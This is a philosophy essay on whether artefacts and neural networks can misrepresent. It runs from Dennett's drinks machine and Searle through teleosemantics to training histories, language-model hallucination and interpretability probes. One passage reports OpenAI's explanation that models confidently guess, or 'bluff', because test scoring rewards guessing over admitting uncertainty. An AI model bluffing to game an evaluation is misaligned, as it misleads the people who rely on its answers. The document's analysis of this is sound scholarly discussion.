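Dretske argued that content helps explain why a state came to cause what it does. He conceded that on a particular evening the physical properties of the viewer's state are enough to send her to fetch the saddle. But on his account, states of that type came to have this effect because they had indicated horses. A cow seen at dusk produces the same state, which sends her to fetch the saddle too.

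Lalor thinks Dretske concedes too much, because what people do is more than how their bodies move. When the two Oscars reach for a drink at home, Oscar gets H₂O and Twin Oscar gets XYZ. Lalor also imagines a man who wants briquets for his grill but couldn't recognise one, so he looks up a dealer in the phone book. He might have got them in many other ways, with quite different movements. His wanting briquets is common to them all. A follower of Kim could accept this generalisation and still insist that, in each case, the physical properties of the man, the phone book and the dealer are together enough to get the briquets to the grill.

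## Can an artefact be wrong by its own standard, or only by its users'?

Daniel Dennett approached this question with the example of a drinks machine built to accept US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into an internal state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some slugs (worthless metal discs) also produce Q, by the same laws of physics. The causal facts therefore fit the description "Q detects quarters or slugs" as well as they fit "Q detects quarters". According to Dennett, Q counts as a mistake when caused by a slug only because the people who design, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

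Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters. The two coins have different designs, but their weight, thickness, diameter and metal are the same, so a standard machine responds to both in the same way.

| What produces Q | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
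| A US quarter | Correct | Error |
| A quarter-balboa | Error | Correct |
| A slug | Error | Error |

The machine works in exactly the same way in both countries, but different responses count as mistakes in each. Dennett compares Panama to Twin Earth.

He also asks when the standard changes. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, it is right about the first one it accepts. If it arrived by accident, its first Q in Panama means nothing, though somebody may soon notice that the machine is useful and start using it. A counter inside it that still showed its American total would make no difference. This is easy to accept about a drinks machine, because few people think Q has a meaning apart from what people do with the machine.

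### Original and derived intentionality

John Searle held that artefacts have only derived intentionality, which comes from how others interpret or use them. An encyclopedia, for example, is about thousands of things, but only because people write and consult it. Copying it into a computer that answers typed questions makes it easier to use, but the answers still get their meaning from people. On Searle's view, people's thoughts have original intentionality, which does not depend on anyone else's interpretation.

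Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, describes a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside think they are corresponding with someone who understands Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because a computer that runs one has nothing that the man lacks. Critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. If a misprint in the rulebook led the man to send out a sentence that means "Paris is on the coast", the people outside would receive a false sentence, but he wouldn't have a false belief about Paris.

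Fodor agreed with Searle about artefacts. When Dennett proposed the drinks machine as a simple case of misrepresentation, Fodor told him that it was irrelevant. Dennett thinks it is relevant because people's states are no different in kind from Q. He imagines that the viewer who once mistook a cow for a horse travels to a planet that has no horses but has schmorses, which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. She sees a schmorse. Fodor and Searle would say that there is a fact about whether she wrongly believes she is seeing a horse or rightly believes she is seeing a schmorse, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks that only facts about what her state is for could settle this, just as such facts settle what Q means in Panama. If they don't settle it, he thinks there is no fact about which of the two she believes.

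To support this, Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You have yourself frozen until 2401 and build a robot to carry and protect your capsule. Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger, bargain with other robots and make its own plans, some of which may turn out badly for you. If no artefact has original intentionality, this robot doesn't either, however clever it is. But Richard Dawkins describes living bodies as "survival machines" that natural selection has built to preserve genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality derives from yours, then yours derives from your genes.

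Dennett admits that this conclusion is awkward, because genes can't represent anything. By the usual definition, derived intentionality depends on somebody's interpretation or use, and natural selection involves neither. Human thoughts could therefore depend on selection and still have original intentionality. But the story does show that getting its purposes from outside itself doesn't distinguish the robot from people, who got theirs that way too. Anyone who thinks the robot is different has to explain why it matters that its purposes came from a designer with thoughts of her own, even four hundred years later, when the robot is pursuing plans she never considered. Dretske told Dennett that an artefact might acquire original intentionality by learning, but could not have it at the moment of its creation.

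Dennett also concludes that when two accounts of what something is for are equally well supported, there is no fact about which is right. This is plausible for a machine that has just arrived in Panama by mistake. Millikan agrees with Dennett that nature's purposes can fix meanings, but she thinks the history of selection gives many states a definite content. So even if our thoughts get their standards in the way Q does, they need not be as indeterminate as Q is on its first day in Panama.

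### Does computation need an interpreter?

Dennett and Searle disagree about people, but they agree that what Q means depends on the machine's users. Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that even describing a machine as computing relies on someone outside it. He is arguing against computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for conscious experience, but his central premise also bears on content.

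Lerchner's premise is that symbolic computation is a description of physical events, not an intrinsic physical process. A transistor may settle at a stable voltage without anyone's help, but he argues that counting a range of slightly different voltages as one symbol, such as "1", is a further step. He calls this step alphabetization and thinks that only a living, experiencing agent, a "mapmaker", can perform it. Suppose a device steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the series could be a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices, and nothing about the voltages favours any of these readings.

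If the premise is true, a machine's state doesn't represent anything just by being a symbol in a computation. The faulty calculator that shows 54 for seven times eight is wrong only because people read its display as a number. The same applies to the numbers inside a neural network, which Lerchner says are also symbols from an alphabet that people supplied.

It doesn't follow that a machine's states can have no content of their own, because content may come from something other than computation. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state means "frog food" because of what such states did for the frog's ancestors, whether or not anybody describes the frog's brain as a computer. Lerchner says that treating a nerve impulse as a symbol also requires a mapmaker. He thinks that brains nevertheless have real concepts because they form them from experience, and that a statistical cluster in a network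 is not a concept of red unless it comes from an experience of red. Someone could reject this view of concepts and still accept everything he says about computation.

He also concedes that sensors and motors solve the "referential aspect" of the problem of connecting symbols to things, although he denies that they give a robot experience. But to be wrong about a wall, a robot needs a state that is about the wall and a standard which that state fails to meet. Whether the robot feels anything is a separate question.

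Critics have concentrated on the link between meaning and experience. IBTimes UK's *DeepMind Scientist's Paper Claims AI Can Simulate Consciousness* reports on a rebuttal, published on the site Real Morality, which argues that Lerchner's paper depends on a contestable theory of meaning. Alex Bogdan objects more specifically that Lerchner treats having a concept as though it already required consciousness, which risks settling the question by definition. This seems to me the strongest objection about content, because without that assumption the argument leaves open whether a machine without experience could have states that are about things.

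Other philosophers reject the premise. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that a system computes when it manipulates "digits", which are states that its own organisation distinguishes and that nobody has to interpret. Lerchner's reply, the melody example, shows that the voltages don't settle what the states are about, but they may still settle which states the circuit treats alike. The next part of the circuit responds the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts whether or not anyone is watching, and however they interpret the series. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which sides with Lerchner, replies that how well a computational description fits a mechanism is not an intrinsic property of the mechanism. That may be true, but the circuit's response is an intrinsic property of the circuit. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan defends her own account of computation against Michael Kirchhoff's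 similar claim that computational models can't be literally true of the systems they describe.

Even if Piccinini is right that a circuit can compute without an interpreter, its states may not be about anything in particular. The melody example illustrates that what is inside a machine doesn't settle what its states are about, as Putnam's two Oscars do for people.

### Systems that detect their own errors

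Bickhard, in *Interactive Knowing*, looks for a standard that belongs to the system itself. He agrees that a correspondence between two things needs an interpreter before it can represent anything. Three dots stand for "s" in Morse code only for people who already know about the dots and the letter. Natural correspondences also need an interpreter. The number of neutrinos that reach a detector in a gold mine depends on fusion in the sun, but people can learn about the sun from that number only if they already know about neutrinos and fusion.

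Bickhard starts with systems that have to keep working to go on existing. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, melts its own wax and draws in fresh air, but it can't switch to doing something else. A bacterium can, and it keeps swimming while it is moving towards more sugar and tumbles when it is moving towards less. Swimming helps to keep it alive only under certain conditions. Bickhard argues that by swimming, the bacterium in effect treats its surroundings as meeting those conditions, and that this can be true or false.

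Suppose an experimenter replaces the sugar with a chemical that has the same effect on the bacterium's swimming but can't feed it. On Bickhard's account, the bacterium is then wrong about its surroundings but has no way to find out. A frog is better able to find out when it is wrong. It may have two flies and a worm within reach while a hawk's shadow passes over, so it needs internal states that indicate what it could do next and what would follow. If it flicks its tongue at a pellet and the meal doesn't follow, its internal processes don't go as indicated, and this failure can affect what it does afterwards.

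Bickhard therefore requires a theory of representation to explain both how a representation can be false and how the system that has it could detect this, at least sometimes. He thinks his rivals' theories fail both tests. To argue against theories based on natural selection, he imagines a lion that, like Swampman, comes into existence by chance. It would behave just like an identical lion in a zoo even though its organs had no selected functions, so he concludes that such functions make no difference to what happens.

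An ordinary thermostat fails Bickhard's second test because it does not detect errors in its own readings. When the room is at 15°C and the setting is 20°C, the thermostat turns on the heating, but its reading is accurate. The room is simply colder than somebody wants it to be. If a lamp warms the sensor to 20°C while the room stays at 15°C, the reading is wrong, and the thermostat turns off the heating without detecting the error.

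A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature, compares the forecast with the next day's reading and adjusts itself comes closer to having its own standard, because its forecast can fail and the failure changes what it does. But the program detects only a disagreement between two of its own states. If the thermometer sticks at 12°C, the program will "correct" a forecast that was right about the weather. The forecast can be wrong about the weather, and not just different from the reading, only if the program is answerable to the weather. It is natural to say that it is answerable because people built it to predict the weather.

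Bickhard has a reason to treat the forecaster differently from the frog. A frog that is wrong too often about flies will starve, whereas an inaccurate forecaster keeps running until somebody switches it off. The robot that protects your capsule is a harder case. It stops if it can't find energy, but its body doesn't fall apart without constant activity, as a bacterium's does. Bickhard's account doesn't require a system to be alive in the ordinary sense, so he could accept that some future robot could be wrong by its own standard.

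The account is less successful at specifying what a system is wrong about. Swimming helps the bacterium only if there is sugar ahead, no poison and no sudden frost. If its state represents every condition that success requires as met, the content becomes absurdly specific, which is also an objection to Millikan's theory. If the viewer at dusk saddles the cow and it doesn't behave as she expected, she can tell that something was wrong, but that failure alone doesn't determine whether her state meant "horse" or "animal that takes a saddle".

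### What a representation is applied to

Robert Cummins criticised causal theories because they made error hard to explain, and later, in 1996, he proposed his own account of it. He distinguished a representation's content from its target, which is what the system is using it to represent on a particular occasion, and defined error as a mismatch between the two.

A chess program might keep a record whose target is the current position on the board. If the program misses a bishop's move, the record's content is still that the bishop is on its old square, so the record is wrong. With the same content, the record would be accurate if the program were using it to represent the position one move earlier.

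Cummins avoids the disjunction problem by separating a state's target from its content. When a cow sets off a viewer's state, the cow is only the target, and what the state represents doesn't depend on how the viewer uses it. He holds that content depends on shared structure, as a map fits the streets it depicts. This view is open to Fodor's old objection that one thing can resemble many others. A plan of one housing estate, for example, may also fit another by the same builder.

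Cummins's distinction between a representation's content and its target also helps show what users contribute. The chess program's record is wrong about this game because the programmer gave part of the program the job of tracking it. Even if shared structure gives a state its content without anyone's help, an artefact is wrong by its own standard only if something other than its users' purposes determines its targets. Cummins's account identifies this condition but doesn't show that any machine meets it.

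### Sentences from language models

If a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, prints "Paris is on the coast", people would ordinarily call the sentence false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that it has no meaning, and so can't be false. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have them.

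Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the flying animal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her friends think she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call what she said false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her friends had good reason to understand it differently.

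They then extend the argument to all words. The same sounds could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something has to determine which one a speaker is using. When Sita says "there is something in the boot", she may mean the back of a car, as in Britain, or a piece of footwear, as in Canada. Convention limits what she can mean, since she can't expect Canadians to think of a car. Within those limits, they argue, her intention determines which convention applies.

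The argument for the second premise is that models trained only on text have no information about the things words refer to, and that the way models process text leaves no room for the required attitudes. Many models are now trained on images too, so the first point applies to fewer of them than it once did.

A common reply is that a model can defer to other speakers. Most people who use the name "Aristotle" have had no contact with him, and they refer to him because others did before them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that deference sometimes fixes meaning. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, and her word "bat" means whatever the speaker's did. But they think such cases are rare for ambiguous words.

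*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) gives a different argument that model-written text has meaning. Grindrod doubts that language models have mental states with content, but he argues that words, unlike thoughts, belong to an existing linguistic system, which a model can draw on to use them meaningfully. He applies Millikan's theory of language and Gareth Evans's account of how communities use names. On the view he takes from Evans, a model can use a name that people have already established, but it can't help to establish one.

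Grindrod still has to distinguish the model from an ant that happens to trace the shape of a sentence in the sand. The difference is presumably that the model, unlike the ant, produces its sentences because of how English speakers have used those words. The model is also sensitive to context. Grindrod describes how the vector (a list of numbers) that represents "bank" differs between a passage about rivers and one about loans. This sensitivity connects the model's use of an ambiguous word with one of the word's established senses, though it isn't an intention.

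The example of Sita shows at most that a speaker's intention, when she has one, overrides the context. It doesn't show that words mean nothing without one. If a model prints "a bat is stuck in the window" and the context favours neither sense, perhaps there is no fact about which kind of bat the sentence is about. But that would make only some of its sentences indeterminate, and "Paris is on the coast" isn't ambiguous in that way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can insist that even the Paris sentence isn't English without intentions. Grindrod's view fits ordinary practice better, since a reader who understood that sentence in the usual way and believed it would have a false belief about Paris.

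On either view, we can't infer from a false sentence that the model has a false internal state. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the sentence isn't false. If Grindrod is right, it is false because of what English speakers mean by "Paris" and "coast", whatever is happening inside the model. The model might have no state about Paris, or it might have one that correctly represents Paris as inland and print the sentence because a user asked for a story about a seaside holiday there.

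## Can training give a neural network states that can be wrong?

A network can output a false sentence without having a false internal state. An internal state can be wrong only if something gives it a correctness condition. According to teleosemantic theories, selected functions do this in animals. A network has no ancestors, but its training history explains why its internal states are as they are.

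Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how training works. A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A loss function measures how badly the network has done on a training example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If the network classifies pictures, for instance, the loss for one picture may be −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the picture's label. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. In gradient descent, the usual method, each weight changes as follows:

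new weight = old weight − η × (rate at which the loss rises as this weight rises)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The algorithm raises or lowers each weight, whichever would reduce the loss.

Training resembles natural selection in that the weights end up as they are because of their effects. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training therefore provides the history of selection that teleosemantics requires. They note that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent always moves the weights towards a lower loss, but they don't think this difference matters, since each process provides a sense in which a system can do well or badly. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares gradient descent to selection among the random weights that a network starts with, and adds that, unlike in evolution, no new variation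 appears later.

Neander's definition of a function doesn't fit training exactly, because it refers to what a part did for an organism's ancestors. Gradient descent usually changes a single network instead of selecting among the offspring of many. Training is more like a child learning to recognise horses than like evolution, since the child doesn't have competing copies either, and both Dretske and Millikan allow that learning can create functions.

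### Wentworth and Petersen's proposal

In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, John Wentworth and Steve Petersen apply this idea to interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. Researchers often look for a pattern of activity that occurs if and only if, say, horses are involved. Suppose a network has a pattern that stands for horses, and a cow at night sometimes sets it off. Researchers who rely on correlation may conclude that the pattern has several meanings, when the network has mistaken the cow for a horse.

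Wentworth and Petersen propose that a state stands for what training optimised it to track. If training optimised a state to occur exactly when horses are present, it stands for horses, even if the optimisation was imperfect and cows sometimes set it off. Researchers would then have to study the pressures during training as well as the finished network. Wentworth says he isn't sure this is the right approach, but he offers it as evidence that the problem can be tackled, since methods that use only correlation don't address it.

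Correlation may also become a worse guide as networks grow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) reports a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more coincidental correlations between their activity and whatever property a researcher is studying. A researcher who searches a very large network for activity that correlates with horses is likely to find some, whether or not the network uses it.

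### Shea on tasks and feedback

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has a more detailed theory of how learning could give states content. As Williams explains it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the theory's starting point is that an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that produced it. Shea describes three processes through which outcomes can have this effect: natural selection, a contribution to the survival of an individual system, and learning from feedback.

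A state then gets its content from a relation that the system exploits to achieve such outcomes. The relation may be a correlation or a structural correspondence, like the one between a map and a town. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain are each most active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. If the rat uses this pattern of activity to find a short route to food, and succeeds because the pattern matches the layout of its surroundings, the cells represent that layout and will misrepresent it if someone moves a wall.

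A correspondence counts as exploited only if it meets two conditions. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal side of the correspondence. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. Second, the match must help explain the system's success. The activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between some asteroids, but that match doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

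Landau and Keren point out that Shea's theory also makes the problem of Swampman, the accidental copy of a man, less serious. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it once he starts to learn from feedback. Suppose a network's random starting weights happened to be identical to those of a trained network. On Shea's view, its states would mean nothing yet, although it would give the same answers as the trained network.

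*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects to using theories of this kind to explain how representation first arises, because selection can fix a state's content only if something already uses the state in an organised way, and that use is part of what needs explaining. The objection is serious if using a state means treating it as being about something. In a network, however, later layers at first only multiply and add the numbers they receive from earlier ones. Gradient descent changes the earlier and later layers together, so an organised use can develop from processing that wasn't about anything.

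### Thirty raccoons

Suppose a company trains a network on photographs that its staff have labelled. The staff labelled 1,000 of them "cat", but 30 of these show raccoons. The network develops an internal state that leads it to answer "cat". Later, a new photograph of a raccoon triggers that state. The state is wrong if it means "cat", but it may be right if it means "what the staff would label 'cat'".

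The loss supports the second content, because the algorithm compared the network's answers with the labels, not with the animals. When the state occurred for one of the 30 raccoons, the answer matched the label and the loss was low, just as it was for the 970 cats. The raccoons therefore help explain why the network has its "cat" state, whereas the viewer's mistaking cows for horses at dusk doesn't help explain why she relies on her "horse" state.

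The other photographs in the training set matter too. Suppose the staff also labelled 570 similar raccoons "raccoon", so that 5% of the 600 raccoons have the label "cat". If the network can't distinguish the 30 from the others, it achieves the lowest average loss by giving "cat" a probability of 0.05 for every raccoon. In that case, training discouraged the state from occurring for raccoons, which it would not have done if the 30 were the only raccoons in the set.

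| What sets off the state | If it means "cat" | If it means "what gets labelled 'cat'" |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 970 cats | Correct | Correct |
| One of the 30 mislabelled raccoons | Error | Correct |
| A new raccoon, when the 30 were the only ones in training | Error | Correct, if the staff would label it as before |
| A new raccoon, when 570 others had the label "raccoon" | Error | Probably an error |

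In the last case, the network has made a mistake by the standard of its training history, whichever content we choose. In the case before it, the history of the loss supports the content "what gets labelled 'cat'", and by that standard the network has made no mistake.

Someone who thinks the state means "cat" can appeal to more of the network's history. The staff were trying to label cats, and the company may have trained several networks, tested them on carefully checked photographs and kept the one that did best. That choice would have favoured networks that respond to cats and not to raccoons. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) suggest in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that design choices like these are a kind of selection.

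This reply relies on what the company wanted, and in the dialogue Petersen says that a raccoon classified as a cat is an error only by our standard. But people's aims can cause a history of selection whose result doesn't depend on how they interpret it afterwards. Breeders wanted pointers to find game birds, and a pointer that freezes in front of a decoy has made a mistake even if no breeder is watching. The harder problem is that the network's history includes both the loss, which rewarded classifying the 30 raccoons as cats, and the company's choice, which didn't. The proposal to look at what training optimised a state to track includes no rule for deciding which of the two fixes the content.

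The network may also have learned something simpler than either content. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) discusses a network that sorts cats from dogs when the rule "white means dog" happens to work on the training pictures. Training constrains the network only on those pictures, and a state that responds to whiteness would keep the loss low there because the white animals were labeled "dog". The disagreement between Neander and Millikan about the frog therefore applies to networks as well.

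One reader who commented on the dialogue suggests looking at future selection instead. On this view, if an engineer notices the raccoon and retrains the network so that the state stops responding to raccoons, the earlier response was a mistake. That is the expected answer. But if the company deletes the network tonight, there is no future selection, so the same response to the same photograph would not be a mistake.

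### What next-word prediction rewards

Language models first learn by predicting text. The model reads part of a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that follows. Suppose the passage comes from a flat-earther's essay and reads "whatever they teach in schools, the earth is". The next word is "flat", so a model that gives "flat" a high probability has a low loss.

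At least three internal states could help a language model predict the word "flat" in a text whose author thinks the earth is flat. One would mean that the earth is flat, another that the author thinks so, and a third that the word "flat" comes next. Only the first is false, but all three can lead to the same prediction and so to the same loss. A false state can therefore help the model predict as well as a true one would. Petersen says that, by its own standard, the model is predicting well and not misrepresenting anything. That is true of its prediction, but it doesn't show which of the three states the model has.

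Williams gives another example of the difference between predicting words and getting facts right. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anybody hears about it for a while, so people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the move still answers "Warsaw", which is a failure if its task is to name the capital but a success if its task is to predict what people write. A model trained solely on text was shaped only by prediction, so on Shea's theory its task is to predict what people write.

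The model might still have states about Poland, because an internal state might represent the actual capitals in order to predict words. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a text by somebody bad at geography, and that starts from the real capitals and then moves away from them. Millikan's hoverflies similarly follow a rule about turning in order to catch females. If the model's predictions succeed because one of its states matches the real capitals, that state can be wrong about them, even though the model's overall task is to predict text.

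But the model might rely on which words occur together. This would often give the same answers, but not always, since people may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Williams proposes changing a model's internal states to test whether its predictions depend more on those states' match with geography or with word use. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else, which confuses what shaped a system with everything the system does.

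### Human ratings and checked answers

Most chatbots go through further training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human ratings can give a model a function that concerns the world. They distinguish the model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from further functions it performs by predicting tokens. If raters reward true answers because they are true, producing true answers becomes one of these further functions, and the model misrepresents when it produces a false one, however often it does so. Williams agrees that ratings can make a difference, since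 a false answer then counts against the model because of what it means.

However, raters reward what they believe to be true. If a rater thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, the answer "Sydney" earns a reward. Suppose 30 of 1,000 approved answers are plausible but false. Like the 30 raccoons, these answers helped to shape the model. "What raters accept" therefore fits the whole history of rewards, while "what is true" fits only most of it. Having raters look up each answer would reduce the difference but wouldn't remove it.

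Some training replaces the raters with an automatic check. If a program compares the model's answer to an arithmetic problem with a stored solution, any errors in the stored solutions are like the mislabelled raccoons. But if the model writes a program and a computer runs it, the reward depends on what the program does, not on anyone's opinion of it. A state that tracks whether the program will finish could then be wrong about the program itself. Even here, it can be unclear whether a state represents "works" or only "passes the tests", because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. And training on programs gives no obvious function to a state about Paris or Poland.

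Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can set a temporary standard. If a user gives a model several colour words with their numeric colour codes and then asks about a new colour, the model can get the answer wrong. They treat this use of examples as a kind of learning, because some research finds that it works like gradient descent even though the weights stay the same. But the model can already do what the prompt asks, so it is less clear that the examples select anything, and they may only show what the user wants.

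### Two explanations of hallucination

People say a language model hallucinates when it confidently states a falsehood, such as the title of a book that nobody wrote. OpenAI published an explanation of this in September 2025. *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) describes OpenAI's argument and rejects it.

OpenAI argues that the usual tests encourage models to guess. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer scored −1, guessing would score −0.6 on average, and "I don't know" would be the better answer. OpenAI therefore recommends changing the scoring to encourage models to express uncertainty.

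Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that hallucination is unavoidable in the transformer, the design behind most language models. In their view, a transformer represents only which tokens tend to occur together, not facts. When its training text contains little about a topic, it produces whatever continuation fits the pattern. Its probabilities reflect how common a continuation is, not whether the model has learned the answer. They built an external program, the Licensing Oracle, that checks a model's claims against a store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

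Neither explanation implies that the model has a false belief about the book. If OpenAI is right, the model may have information about its own uncertainty, and the invented title may be a bluff that doesn't come from a false state. If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right, the model has no states about books, so the title is false only by the standards of people who read it.

The Licensing Oracle's success doesn't settle the dispute. An editor who checks every claim in a newspaper can stop false reports from appearing, but that doesn't show that the reporters have no beliefs. Ackermann and Emanuilov also say that a transformer has to produce some continuation, but "I don't know" is a continuation too. They accept that a model can learn to print it but deny that the model could know when to do so. That denial depends on their claim that the model's states carry no information about what it knows.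 Researchers would have to study the internals of models to establish that claim.

Guesses could still misrepresent even if the scoring encourages them. If one in five of a model's guesses is right, the model earns points only for those. If those successes explain why the model guesses, then on Millikan's theory the other four in five are false, like a beaver's false alarms.

### Does training select any single part?

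All these arguments assume that a particular state inside a network can have a function. Several readers of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue doubt this, because training rewards the output of the whole network. One suggests that a network could recognise objects perfectly with parts that each respond to "horse or night cow or submarine", if it had enough of them in the right arrangement. Another points out that a part responding to cats and some raccoons might feed into a later part that corrects for the raccoons. It would then be odd to say that the network had mistaken a raccoon for a cat.

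Natural selection also acts on whole animals, yet hearts have functions because we can say what they contributed to the animals' survival. Gradient descent is more fine-grained in one way, since it calculates how the loss depends on each weight. But it holds the other weights fixed in that calculation, which can show that changing a weight would reduce the loss, not that the weight has a function we could describe separately. So the objection doesn't rule out functions for parts, but researchers can't assume that a part has one merely because the whole network does well.

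*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) proposes a way to assign content to parts of a network without asking what training did to each part. It compares the network with a simpler model of how to do the same task. Suppose the task depends on whether two shapes are the same, and the simpler model has a variable for this. If a pattern in the network, which may be spread over many units, plays nearly the same causal role as the variable, it has the same content. When the network departs from the simpler model and treats two different shapes as the same, it misrepresents them, which helps explain why it gives the wrong answer.

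This account explains well how a single step inside a network can be wrong. But a more complicated model, with a variable for "the same shape, or one of these two pairs", would fit the network perfectly, and no step would count as an error. The simpler model is preferable because it describes how to do the task correctly, so the account still needs something, such as training, to determine what the task is.

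### Can a text-only system be wrong about the world?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system that learns only from text can't learn what words mean. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable and listens to messages between castaways on two islands until it can imitate one of them. The octopus has never seen a coconut, and nothing links the word "coconut" to coconuts for it. On Shea's theory, the corresponding worry is that a text-only model has no tasks that involve coconuts, since its inputs and outputs are all text.

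Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people can think about enriched uranium without having been near it. Text about uranium exists partly because of uranium, so a causal chain runs from the metal to the model. Williams is more cautious because people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so a word's occurrence is a poor sign that the thing it refers to is present.

Giving the model senses wouldn't settle whether it represents the world, either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "coconut" with the look and feel of coconuts, but it would still only be predicting recordings. Millière and Buckner conclude that a model needs neither a body nor pictures to represent the world, and that having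 them isn't enough. Whether it represents the world depends on whether its training selected states for doing so.

Goldstein and Levinstein add that a capable system could form hypotheses about what produced the text it reads, as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit there is little direct evidence that language models do this. They also argue that the objection from training would also apply to human thought. Natural selection favored having children rather than believing truths, but representing the world accurately often helped people have children. Predicting text might likewise require a model to represent some of the things the text is about.

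*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes the more modest view that any reference a language model has is derivative. The world shapes what people do and say, their language shapes the training data, and training turns patterns in the data into numbers. The model's states would be about coconuts because people's words are. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the model depends on people for this, but they distinguish how a state came to have its content from whether it has any. A man who has only read about coconuts depends on other people for his thoughts about them, but he can still be wrong about how they taste.

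## What experiment would show that a network misrepresents?

Even if training gives some of a network's states a standard to meet, researchers still have to find those states and tell when one fails to meet it. Suppose a captioning network is given a photograph of a cow at dusk and outputs "a horse in a field". The error may be in an internal state about the animal or in a later step that produces the words. To find out which, researchers use probes, which read properties off internal states, and interventions, which change those states.

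### What a probe shows

To build a probe for horses, researchers run the network on many photographs and record the numbers that one of its layers produces for each. They train a small classifier to predict from these numbers whether a photograph shows a horse, then test it on new photographs. If it does well, the layer's activity carries information about horses.

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes this exact with a measure from information theory:

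information = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about a property Z before anyone looks at the activity h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so subtracting the loss from H(Z) gives the minimum information that h carries about Z. If half the photographs show horses, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits. A probe with a high loss shows little about how much information the activity carries, because a better probe might find more.

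*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) points out that even an excellent probe shows only a correlation. The network may never use the information that researchers can extract from its activity. A powerful probe may also do most of the processing needed to extract the information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the retina, whose signals contain information about which objects a person is looking at, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, and they train the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison. They may also give each word an arbitrary label and check that the probe can't learn those labels, which it could do only by memorising them.

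Probes for truth show why these precautions matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes early studies that trained probes to tell from a language model's activity whether a sentence was true. In one study, the researchers claimed to extract the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that existing probes generalised badly to new kinds of sentence, and argued that a state counts as a belief only if it affects what the model does. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with better datasets and with interventions.

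### Harding's three criteria

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property, and a test for each.

| Criterion | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activity carries information about the property | A probe predicts the property on new inputs |
| Use | The network uses that information in its task | Making the state less informative about the property makes the output worse in the expected way |
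| Misrepresentation | The state can be wrong about the property | On an input where the network fails, changing the state to match the truth makes the output better in the expected way |

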